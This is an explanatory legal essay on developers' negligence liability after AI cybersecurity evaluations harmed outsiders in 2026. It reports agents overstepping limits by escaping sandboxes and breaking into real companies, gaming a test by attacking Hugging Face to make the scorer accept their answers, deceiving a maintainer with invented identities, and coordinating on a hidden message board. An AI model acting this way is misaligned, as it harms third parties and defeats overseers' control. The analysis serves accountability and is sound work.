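# Liability for AI developers when evaluations harm third parties

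## What happens when an AI test harms an outsider?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. In 2026 several of these tests harmed third parties, meaning people and organisations that had no contract with the developer covering the test. Models told to attack a mock target instead attacked real organisations and took passwords and private data from them. One model spread malicious code to machines whose owners had only installed a free software package.

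Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. The laws that decide whether a developer is liable for a test gone wrong mostly predate the models. They include negligence law, computer intrusion statutes, and contract law. How they apply depends on details such as who controlled the test, what separated the model from the internet, and what the outsider lost. The incidents of 2026 differ considerably on all of these points.

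### Why developers lower the safeguards

An evaluation is a test that a developer or its partner runs to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. In the 2026 incidents, the models ran as agents, meaning software let each model issue commands on a computer, read the results and continue for hours without a human directing the steps.

Publicly released models normally come with classifiers, which are separate filters that look for and block dangerous requests or actions. If the filters stay on during an evaluation, the results reflect the filters as much as the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explained in an August 2026 technical report that it turns them off in cybersecurity tests to estimate the most a model could do, and uses the results to design the protections the model needs before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several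 companies, gives a similar reason in its *Incident Report*. It wants to know what a capable human attacker with access to the open internet could get out of the model.

When a model is tested with its filters off, safety depends on the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

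Few sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent may need to install software to do its task, so OpenAI used an internal server that fetched software packages for the agents, which meant they didn't have to contact the public internet themselves. Some workloads also had limited web browsing. Each of these openings makes the test more realistic but also gives the model another possible way to escape the sandbox.

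### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8 to 21 July

On 8 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym began to reach the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

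The agents searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for material about their test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public view and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, by OpenAI's account, they ran their own code on 41 production workers, the live servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They altered one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

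Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate.

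Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's staff traced the problem to the agents only on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity in the company's own research network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, about a week after the intrusion ended and two months or so after the first signs of trouble in May.

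The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They used a customer's account at a storage company, which OpenAI does not name, to store stolen credentials and attack tools. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched part of the attack from there. They also copied rows from private datasets on Hugging Face and a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account. OpenAI found no evidence of damage to the storage company beyond the use of that account, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not breached. Customers of these companies may therefore also have a complaint, though their losses are smaller and much harder to value.

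### Anthropic's four break-ins

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. On 30 July it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

All six runs took place in test environments operated by Irregular, which IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes as a cybersecurity lab and one of Anthropic's outside testing partners. The exercises were capture-the-flag tests, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the access until the July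 review. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models therefore did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet.

In the case Anthropic judged most serious in its effects, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the web domain of a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company after failing to reach the mock target, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment of 9 September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

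The harm spread furthest in a run of Claude Mythos 5. A document in the fictional environment included instructions for employees to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry where most Python users get their software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a scanner that a security company uses to check new packages for malware. The model had not selected this company as a target, but the hidden code sent it the company's credentials, and it used them to enter the company's database.

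In the remaining case from the July report, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, broke into one company's web application, and stopped the attack once it concluded in its reasoning that the machine was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

A fourth incident came to light in August. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found only while gathering material for METR's independent review of the incidents. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access to an outsider's system. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, the model then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal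 information. The session ended when the model used up its allotment of text. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad as these four. Irregular had built the tests in all four.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the models had received false information about their surroundings. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real, and it described their conduct as showing "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Recklessness is also a legal term, but a court would apply it to the company and its staff. The revision could still matter in court. If the cause was a badly configured machine, a claimant has to ask who should have checked the configuration. If the models' own tendencies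 contributed, the claimant also has to ask what Anthropic knew about those tendencies when it started the test.

### Tests that reached people

AISI had its own incident in the same weeks. Between 25 and 28 July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files designed to get them to run harmful code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

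AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, so no model had to escape containment. It conceded that it had not revisited that choice quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, which the law firm Pinsent Masons lists among the contributing factors it identified in AISI's technical report. A claimant would probably find these decisions easier to criticise than a safeguard that failed because of an unknown flaw. But there may be little to claim for. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs of Mythos 5 that "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true, because deceiving a volunteer and wasting an afternoon of their time affects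 a real person but may not be something a court would compensate.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports the mildest cases. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

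In a case that drew wide attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders on 18 July, saying that it might have information about a killing. It had found the site while inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages, as its test required. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's filter marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The model's instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but Anthropic wrote that they "did not rule out form submissions", in a report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The case shows that tests unrelated to hacking can also put outsiders at risk.

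### What a claimant would have to prove

Much of the press described the models as "going rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, objected that such language obscures human responsibility, and quoted the researcher Kate Crawford on a "shell game" in which designer, deployer and customer can each blame someone else. Blaming the model, however, does not help a defendant in court. A model is not a legal person, owns nothing and cannot be sued, so any claim has to name a company, a public body or a human being.

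Most claims by outsiders harmed in an AI test would be in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order a remedy. Trespass and defamation are torts, but the most common by far is negligence, which is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A negligence claimant must show that each of four elements is more likely true than not.

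- **Duty.** The law must recognise that the defendant owed the claimant some care in the first place.
- **Breach.** The defendant's conduct fell short of reasonable care.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, or the breach contributed substantially to it, and the link between the two is not too remote.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

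The security company whose scanner ran the PyPI package illustrates how the elements of negligence would apply. To establish duty, the company would have to persuade a court that Anthropic owed care to a business it had never dealt with. To show breach, it could point out that Anthropic failed to check that the test machines were offline and had no one watching the runs, which lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours in the four incidents. On causation, the company could cite Anthropic's published account of how its model got into the company's systems, but Anthropic might answer that the scanner treated unknown packages as safe to install. Damage would depend on what the company spent or lost after the intrusion. The open-source maintainer who turned down the malicious code is in a different position, because negligence law does not compensate people for harm they avoided.

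Reasonable care depends partly on which dangers a careful person would foresee. The incidents have made it harder for a developer that runs a similar test today to argue that nobody had thought of this danger. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

Strict liability requires defendants to pay for harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. American courts apply it to a few activities and relationships, such as blasting with explosives, keeping wild animals and selling defective products. OpenAI can argue against a negligence claim that its sandbox was reasonable and failed because of a flaw nobody knew about. That argument would not help under strict liability, and the dispute would instead be about whether strict liability covers AI testing.

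### Remedies, and the neighbouring branches of law

The usual remedy in tort is damages, money meant to put the claimant where they would have been without the wrong. In rare cases of very bad conduct, an American court may add punitive damages to punish the defendant. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. For example, a judge might order a developer to delete data that its model had copied, or forbid tests with live internet access. Because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, a claimant generally has to show that the harm is continuing or likely to recur, so a single intrusion that ended months ago may not be enough.

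All of this is civil law, in which the injured party brings the case and a losing defendant usually pays damages. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison. The same break-in can lead to both kinds of case. The main federal statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, creates crimes and also allows some victims to sue. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, however, and there is no sign in any of these incidents that an employee wanted the model to attack an outsider.

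Parties to a contract choose their obligations and owe them to each other, whereas tort duties apply between strangers. The owners of the 15 machines that ran the malicious package had no agreement with Anthropic, which leaves them with tort and the intrusion statutes. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and the terms between them might support a further claim or might limit one. GitHub, the code-hosting platform on which AISI's agents created their false identities, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. A contract between Anthropic and Irregular can settle which of them finally bears a loss, for instance through an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses or legal bills), but it cannot take away the claim of an outsider who never signed it. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone",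 but this describes how its engineers meant to work and does not decide who pays.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California and federal law matter most here. The United States has no general federal law of tort or contract. Each state has its own, and federal courts apply state law to ordinary negligence claims. A claimant can nearly always sue a company in its home state, and contracts drafted by California companies often choose California law. Federal law applies through particular statutes, most importantly the one on computer intrusion. California's rules will not necessarily decide a given case, because courts also consider where the harm occurred. A victim in New York or Paris may therefore have an argument for applying the law of that place. A claim against AISI would raise questions of British law and government immunity from suit.

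## How careful must a developer be when it tests a dangerous model?

California negligence law is based on *Civil Code section 1714*, first enacted in 1872, which makes everyone responsible for injuries that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes to others. A developer therefore owes a duty of care by default to a company whose server its AI model breaks into, even if the two have no contract or earlier dealings. A developer that thinks it should not owe this duty has to persuade a judge to make an exception.

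### Why a developer owes care to strangers

The leading case on exceptions to section 1714 is *Rowland v. Christian* (Peters, 1968), in which the California Supreme Court held that judges should make no exception unless public policy clearly supports it. James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when the cracked porcelain handle of a tap broke in his hand and severed tendons and a nerve. By his account, she had known about the crack for two weeks and did not warn him. Under the older rules, a social guest had to take the host's premises as he found them, but the court discarded those rules.

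Peters also said that before making one, a judge should weigh how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the claimant was injured, how closely the injury is connected to the defendant's conduct, and how much moral blame the conduct deserves. Peters's other factors are the prevention of future harm, how a duty would burden the defendant and affect the community, and whether insurance is available and at what cost.

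Most of these factors favor a duty in hacking tests. A company that orders a model to break into computers can foresee that it may break into the wrong one, and there are usually few steps between the test and the harm to the victim. The developer's best argument against a duty is the effect on the community, because evaluations help protect the public and a company that fears lawsuits might run fewer of them.

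California's highest court accepted an argument of that kind in August 2026. Patients who took an HIV drug sued its maker, Gilead, for allegedly holding back a safer drug to protect its profits. They conceded that the drug they took was not defective. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, held that even if drug makers owe a broader duty of care, the *Rowland* factors require an exception here, partly because a duty could chill pharmaceutical research. AI developers will probably cite this decision, but it fits them poorly. Any harm from Gilead's delay depended on clinical trials that nobody had run and on regulators' decisions, whereas the owners of hacked servers complain of harm that the developer's own test caused, in some cases within hours. Gilead would also have had to pay for years of trials, but a developer can usually make a test safer for much less.

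Groban also noted that judges apply the factors to a whole category of conduct. A court would therefore ask whether companies that test models for hacking ability should generally owe a duty of care to the owners of computers the models can reach. A jury would consider the particular failings of OpenAI or Anthropic later, when deciding whether the company breached that duty.

A bystander, by contrast, generally has no legal duty to help a drowning stranger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a case about young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, Kruger (2021) explained that the general duty falls on a defendant who has "created a risk" or made the claimant's position worse. Courts have kept the bystander rule partly out of respect for individual freedom, and partly because it is hard to decide whom to hold liable when fifty people could have attempted the rescue. There are exceptions,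 such as when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or with the person who does the harm, as an employer has with an employee.

A developer that starts a hacking test has created the risk, so a claimant does not need to show a special relationship with the developer to establish a duty of care. An engineer at another company who noticed the agents' odd traffic and told nobody would usually owe the victims no such duty, because the engineer did not create the risk.

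OpenAI's most debatable decision was to let a test continue, which might look like a mere failure to act. Kruger rejected judging such a failure separately from whether the defendant's conduct as a whole created the risk. Letting a dangerous test continue is part of running it, just as failing to brake is part of driving.

### Putting a price on care

Once a duty exists, the parties dispute whether the developer breached it. The best-known approach to breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a federal case of 1947. A barge broke loose in New York harbour while the attendant who should have been on board was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is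 less than P times L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the expected loss that it prevents. Suppose that a test has a 4% chance of causing a $100 million loss to outsiders, and that a stronger sandbox costing $2 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from $4 million to $500,000:

(4% − 0.5%) × $100 million = $3.5 million

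The stronger sandbox would cost $2 million and prevent $3.5 million of expected harm, so omitting it is negligent. If a further measure would cost $1 million and reduce the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would prevent only $400,000 of expected harm. A developer that omits this measure is not negligent, even if the loss then happens.

The result depends on the probability of escape, so new information can change it. If the developer reasonably believed at first that the chance of escape was 1%, and that the stronger sandbox would halve it, the expected benefit was $500,000 and did not justify spending $2 million. If an alarm then shows that the chance is really 4%, failing to add the sandbox becomes careless. A court would therefore care a great deal about what OpenAI's staff learned before July.

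L includes the expected losses of everyone the test endangers, not only those of the person who sues. B includes more than money, because a precaution that delays a test or spoils its results also delays the protections that depend on them. A claimant would therefore gain little by challenging the decision to switch off a model's filters, which the test requires. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should have access to "minimally guardrailed" versions of a model where they exist and security permits. The claimant would do better to challenge the safeguards that were supposed to replace the filters, such as the sandbox, the monitoring and the means of stopping a run.

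No jury will get reliable figures for these quantities. Hand himself conceded two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that of the three, only the cost of care could ever be estimated, and often not even that. California juries are normally told about the standard of a reasonably careful person, not the formula. But the formula still describes what the lawyers will argue about, which is how likely the harm was, how bad it could have been, and what it would have cost to prevent.

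### Where the standard comes from

Jurors have no everyday experience of sandboxing a hacking model, so they need evidence of what careful developers do, such as industry custom. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

Breaking with industry custom counts more heavily against a defendant than following it counts in the defendant's favour. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radio receivers would have picked up the storm warnings, but few tug companies supplied them. Hand, who also wrote this decision, still held the tugs' owner responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful, available device, so its usual practice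 cannot set the legal standard of care.

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' troubles are relevant evidence, because if Anthropic also ran hacking tests with nobody watching, then OpenAI's practice was not unusual. But after *The T.J. Hooper*, the claimant can answer that the whole industry's practice was careless.

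The claimant could even compare OpenAI's monitoring software to the radio, because it was already available before the incident. The software checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but OpenAI had concentrated on agents that write code inside the company and less on research tests. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, and it estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, extending it to a huge volume of research runs may have been expensive, and OpenAI could fairly ask a jury to consider that cost.

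The law also judges a specialist by what a reasonable specialist would know, and a company that knows more than its peers has to use what it knows. In this field, some of the relevant warnings are public. In May 2024, more than two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, van der Merwe and colleagues published a set of hypothetical cases. In one of them, researchers assessing a model's abilities prompt it to create a computer worm, which gets through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads worldwide. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought the company could be liable.

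Experts can also help the defence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent escapes like the one at OpenAI. If they are right, an escape does not prove that the developer built the sandbox carelessly, but relying on the sandbox alone becomes harder to justify. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects claimants to face a higher bar while norms for AI safety are still forming, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

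A company's own safety policy may be the most awkward evidence against it, since the company wrote it. The California Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, a 1968 case about a collision with a police car, that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of what due care requires. Such rules are not conclusive, because a firm may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Treating every internal rule as a legal minimum would also give firms a reason to write vaguer ones. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. Proof of that would help a negligence claimant considerably, especially if the company broke a rule that required staff to stop a test.

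The largest developers are now also required by statute to follow some of these policies. SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Kodama and Chen explain that the commitments in the framework are legally binding and that each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's similar RAISE Act will require more detailed frameworks when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

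Only the Attorney General can collect the California penalty, but a private claimant could try to use a violation to establish negligence per se. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. This would be difficult with SB 53, because the law is aimed at catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the break-ins of 2026 were far smaller. The claimant would probably have to offer the broken commitment as ordinary evidence of carelessness and let the jury decide how much it counts. Compliance would not by itself protect the developer, because van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts usually treat obeying regulations as necessary but not sufficient.

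### OpenAI's warning signs, May to 7 July

OpenAI's technical report contains much of the evidence a claimant would want to prove breach. Most of it concerns Artifactory, the internal server from which agents fetched software packages. The table separates what the agents did from what OpenAI's staff saw and did at the time. OpenAI reconstructed some of the agents' actions only later.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
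|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent tried to reach the internet through the server and failed. Others began leaving notes for each other on it. | OpenAI reports no response in these days. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server. In an unrelated workload, agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a web relay on that platform. | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
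| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run used a new flaw to gain administrator rights over the server. | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a stepping stone to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable. | Responders found an administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
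| 5–6 July | Attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. | OpenAI removed a shared password from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes, restricted requests and reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. |
| 7 July | Agents were on the public internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |

A claimant has to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken, and the obvious candidate is pausing the run on 27 June. By then the responders knew that agents in a hacking test were scanning the company's network and using a shared server in ways nobody had intended. A pause would have wasted some computing time and delayed the test, but the staff could not yet measure the risk of continuing, and that uncertainty was itself a reason to pause.

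Causation would be difficult to prove. The agents later escaped through a different flaw from the one they exploited in late June, which OpenAI had blocked before the attack on Hugging Face. The company could argue that stopping one run in June would have changed nothing in July. The claimant would reply that a proper investigation on 27 June would have found the compromised server eight days earlier and left more time to look for other weaknesses. OpenAI also found that the research model's agents had been trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. This gives some support to the argument that stopping earlier might have kept the model from learning the habit, though by late June it may have been too late.

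I think the restart on 7 July is the stronger ground for liability. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the server through a flaw its maker hadn't known about. OpenAI had repaired that flaw, but ExploitGym tests whether models can find new ones, and OpenAI put the agents back to work with the same software in place two days after discovering the takeover. They escaped within about a day. Pausing the tests for another week, or disconnecting the server from the internet, would have been an inconvenience. The restart is also much more closely linked to the harm than OpenAI's conduct in June.

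OpenAI took the server offline on the day it discovered the compromise, closed the routes it knew about and promptly told the vendor. A jury could find this a reasonable response to what looked like a contained internal problem. That conclusion would be harder to reach if witnesses testified that nobody asked whether the server might have a similar flaw elsewhere.

The dates also affect what evidence a jury may hear. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code bars a claimant from proving negligence with improvements that the defendant made after the event, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. On 20 July OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from these research workloads, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. The claimant could not use those steps to prove carelessness, although they might become admissible if OpenAI denied that such measures were feasible.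 The repairs of 5 and 6 July came before the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the rule does not exclude them, and they are evidence of what OpenAI already understood.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. For ordinary negligence, it makes little difference whether staff ignored a sign or missed one that a careful person would have noticed, but it could matter for gross negligence.

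No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the suit as resting on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not negligence, but a private claimant could make the same factual argument in negligence. Part of that argument is that OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. How much this proves about foreseeability depends on when the episodes happened and when OpenAI learned of them. Eighty episodes known before July would be very damaging, but episodes discovered only in the later review would be little evidence of what the company could have predicted.

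OpenAI's main answer is that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, called a zero-day. Security professionals usually accept that excuse, because nobody can patch a flaw before it is found. Liability, however, generally depends more on whether a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm than on exactly how it happened. As the public broadcaster KQED observed, OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to break into another company's servers. A developer that measures a model's ability to find unknown flaws should expect that it may find one. After 5 July the excuse is weaker still, because agents had just found one in the same software.

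The company also writes that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response at the time. Even if this is true, it may not help the company much, because under section 2332 of the Civil Code a principal generally has notice of what its agents (in the legal sense, such as employees) know and ought to pass on. The responders of 27 June had seen the message board. If they did not pass the information on, a claimant can argue that this failure was part of the carelessness.

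The hindsight argument is stronger. OpenAI concedes that, looking back, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A fair-minded juror should not treat this as an admission of fault, because a large research operation produces many alerts, and people who know how events turned out tend to overrate how predictable they were. Courts therefore judge conduct by what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted. The argument works well for the events of May, which happened in different workloads and looked like curiosities. It works less well for 27 June, when responders had connected the main facts, and I do not think it helps OpenAI much for 7 July.

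### Anthropic's open connection

Someone could have discovered the mistaken internet connection in Anthropic's tests by trying to load a public webpage from inside the test machine. This check takes almost no effort, so under Hand's formula even a small chance of serious harm would be enough to require it. Anthropic has written that such tests depend on containment, so it could hardly argue that the connection was a minor detail.

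The developer's best defence is that it reasonably relied on a competent contractor, since Irregular, a specialist, ran the environment. Such reliance is often reasonable, but the defence is less convincing for the one condition that the safety of the whole test depended on, because either company could have checked it in a minute. How the two would divide the responsibility is a separate question.

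Anthropic also lacked the series of warnings that OpenAI had, but mainly because nobody was checking. Negligence covers dangers that a careful person would have discovered as well as those the defendant knew about. When Anthropic did search its records in late July, it notified the affected organisations within four days of starting the review, which suggests that periodic checks would have been practical. The company could reply that its staff knew what to search for only after OpenAI's disclosure, and that even then the search missed a case. Still, I expect a claimant would find breach easier to prove against Anthropic for its earliest incidents than against OpenAI for what happened in May. The comparison with OpenAI's restart in July is closer, because OpenAI took real precautions then, but they proved inadequate and it had already received a serious warning.

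### Proving carelessness from outside

Victims of a test do not normally have the developer's logs, and may not even know that an AI model was responsible. Their own records can provide the first evidence linking the harm to the developer. Hugging Face's investigation, for example, found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the storage account that the agents had used. The developer's public statements can provide further evidence, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. Once a lawsuit is under way, the claimant can demand documents and question employees under oath.

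A claimant who still lacks direct evidence may be able to use *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The doctrine goes back to an English case of 1863, *Byrne v. Boadle*, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows if people handle them carefully. California courts require three things:

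- The accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen unless someone was negligent.
- Something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it.
- The claimant's own voluntary actions did not cause it.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University quoted by Axios, gives the modern example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from that fact without examining the car's data. An AI model that attacks a stranger's server is a less obvious case. If experts testify that capable agents can escape even from well-built sandboxes, an escape no longer implies carelessness and does not meet the doctrine's first requirement. OpenAI could make that argument, but it would be much harder for Anthropic, because a supposedly offline machine does not ordinarily turn out to be online unless someone has failed to check it.

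Control is harder to prove when a contractor ran the test. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses was to blame. The California Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had charge of him and left them to explain what had happened. Someone harmed by a test in one of Irregular's environments might argue that Irregular and Anthropic should both have to explain what happened. The analogy is imperfect because an outsider harmed by an AI test, unlike the patient, did not put himself in the defendants' care.

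The developer may also blame the victim, for instance for the flaws in Hugging Face's systems or for the scanner that ran an unknown package. These points probably matter more to how damages are divided than to whether the developer was careless.

When the doctrine applies, section 646 of the Evidence Code presumes negligence unless the defendant produces evidence that it was careful or that any carelessness did not cause the harm. If the defendant produces that evidence, the presumption disappears and the plaintiff can still lose, although the jury may infer negligence from the accident itself. The doctrine would help Hugging Face little, because it already has OpenAI's detailed account. It would help much more against a developer that had published nothing, because that developer would have to explain its test or risk losing.

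## Which losses can be recovered, and who shares the blame?

A company that proves a developer was careless may still recover only part of its losses. Negligence law covers physical injury and property damage more fully than lost income, and when AI tests go wrong, the victims mostly lose data, staff time and business.

### Lost income without damaged property

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property. California's main decision on it came after a gas storage facility near Los Angeles leaked for four months from October 2015. About 15,000 people temporarily left their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sued the gas company for lost income but did not allege injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) held for a unanimous court that the company had no duty to guard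 against such losses.

The default duty of care in section 1714 therefore covers injury to people and property, while liability for purely financial harm is "the exception, not the rule". Cuéllar's main reason was that financial losses spread with no natural stopping point. The businesses wanted to limit the claim to those within five miles of the leak, but he saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1 miles, or to refuse a supplier ten miles away that had lost just as much. He also drew on federal decisions about shipping accidents, in which judges reasoned that a business can insure its own income more easily than a polluter can insure against the losses of countless strangers.

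The main exception applies when the claimant was the intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant carried out carelessly. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor fell behind on renovating premises that a county rented to a restaurant. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the court let it claim its lost income because the renovation was partly for the restaurant's benefit. A hacked company would struggle to fit this exception, because a developer tests models for its own purposes or the public's, and its contract with a testing partner is not meant to benefit the company the model breaks into.

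The hacked company would do better to argue that the test damaged its property. The shops near the gas leak were only close by, whereas the model entered the company's own machines and may have deleted files on them. Courts have not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property. A California appeal court held in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003) that losing a database was not a "direct physical loss" when the hardware survived, but it was interpreting an insurance policy, not deciding what a wrongdoer owes. The fear of unlimited claims is also weaker when logs record which machines the model entered, as they did for the 41 workers at Hugging Face.

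Cuéllar left room for this argument. In a footnote, he expressed no view on whether the line-drawing problems persist "in cyberspace", and he cited *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer for financial losses after hackers stole their personal data. Unlike a developer whose model attacks a stranger, however, the employer had collected and stored the data itself.

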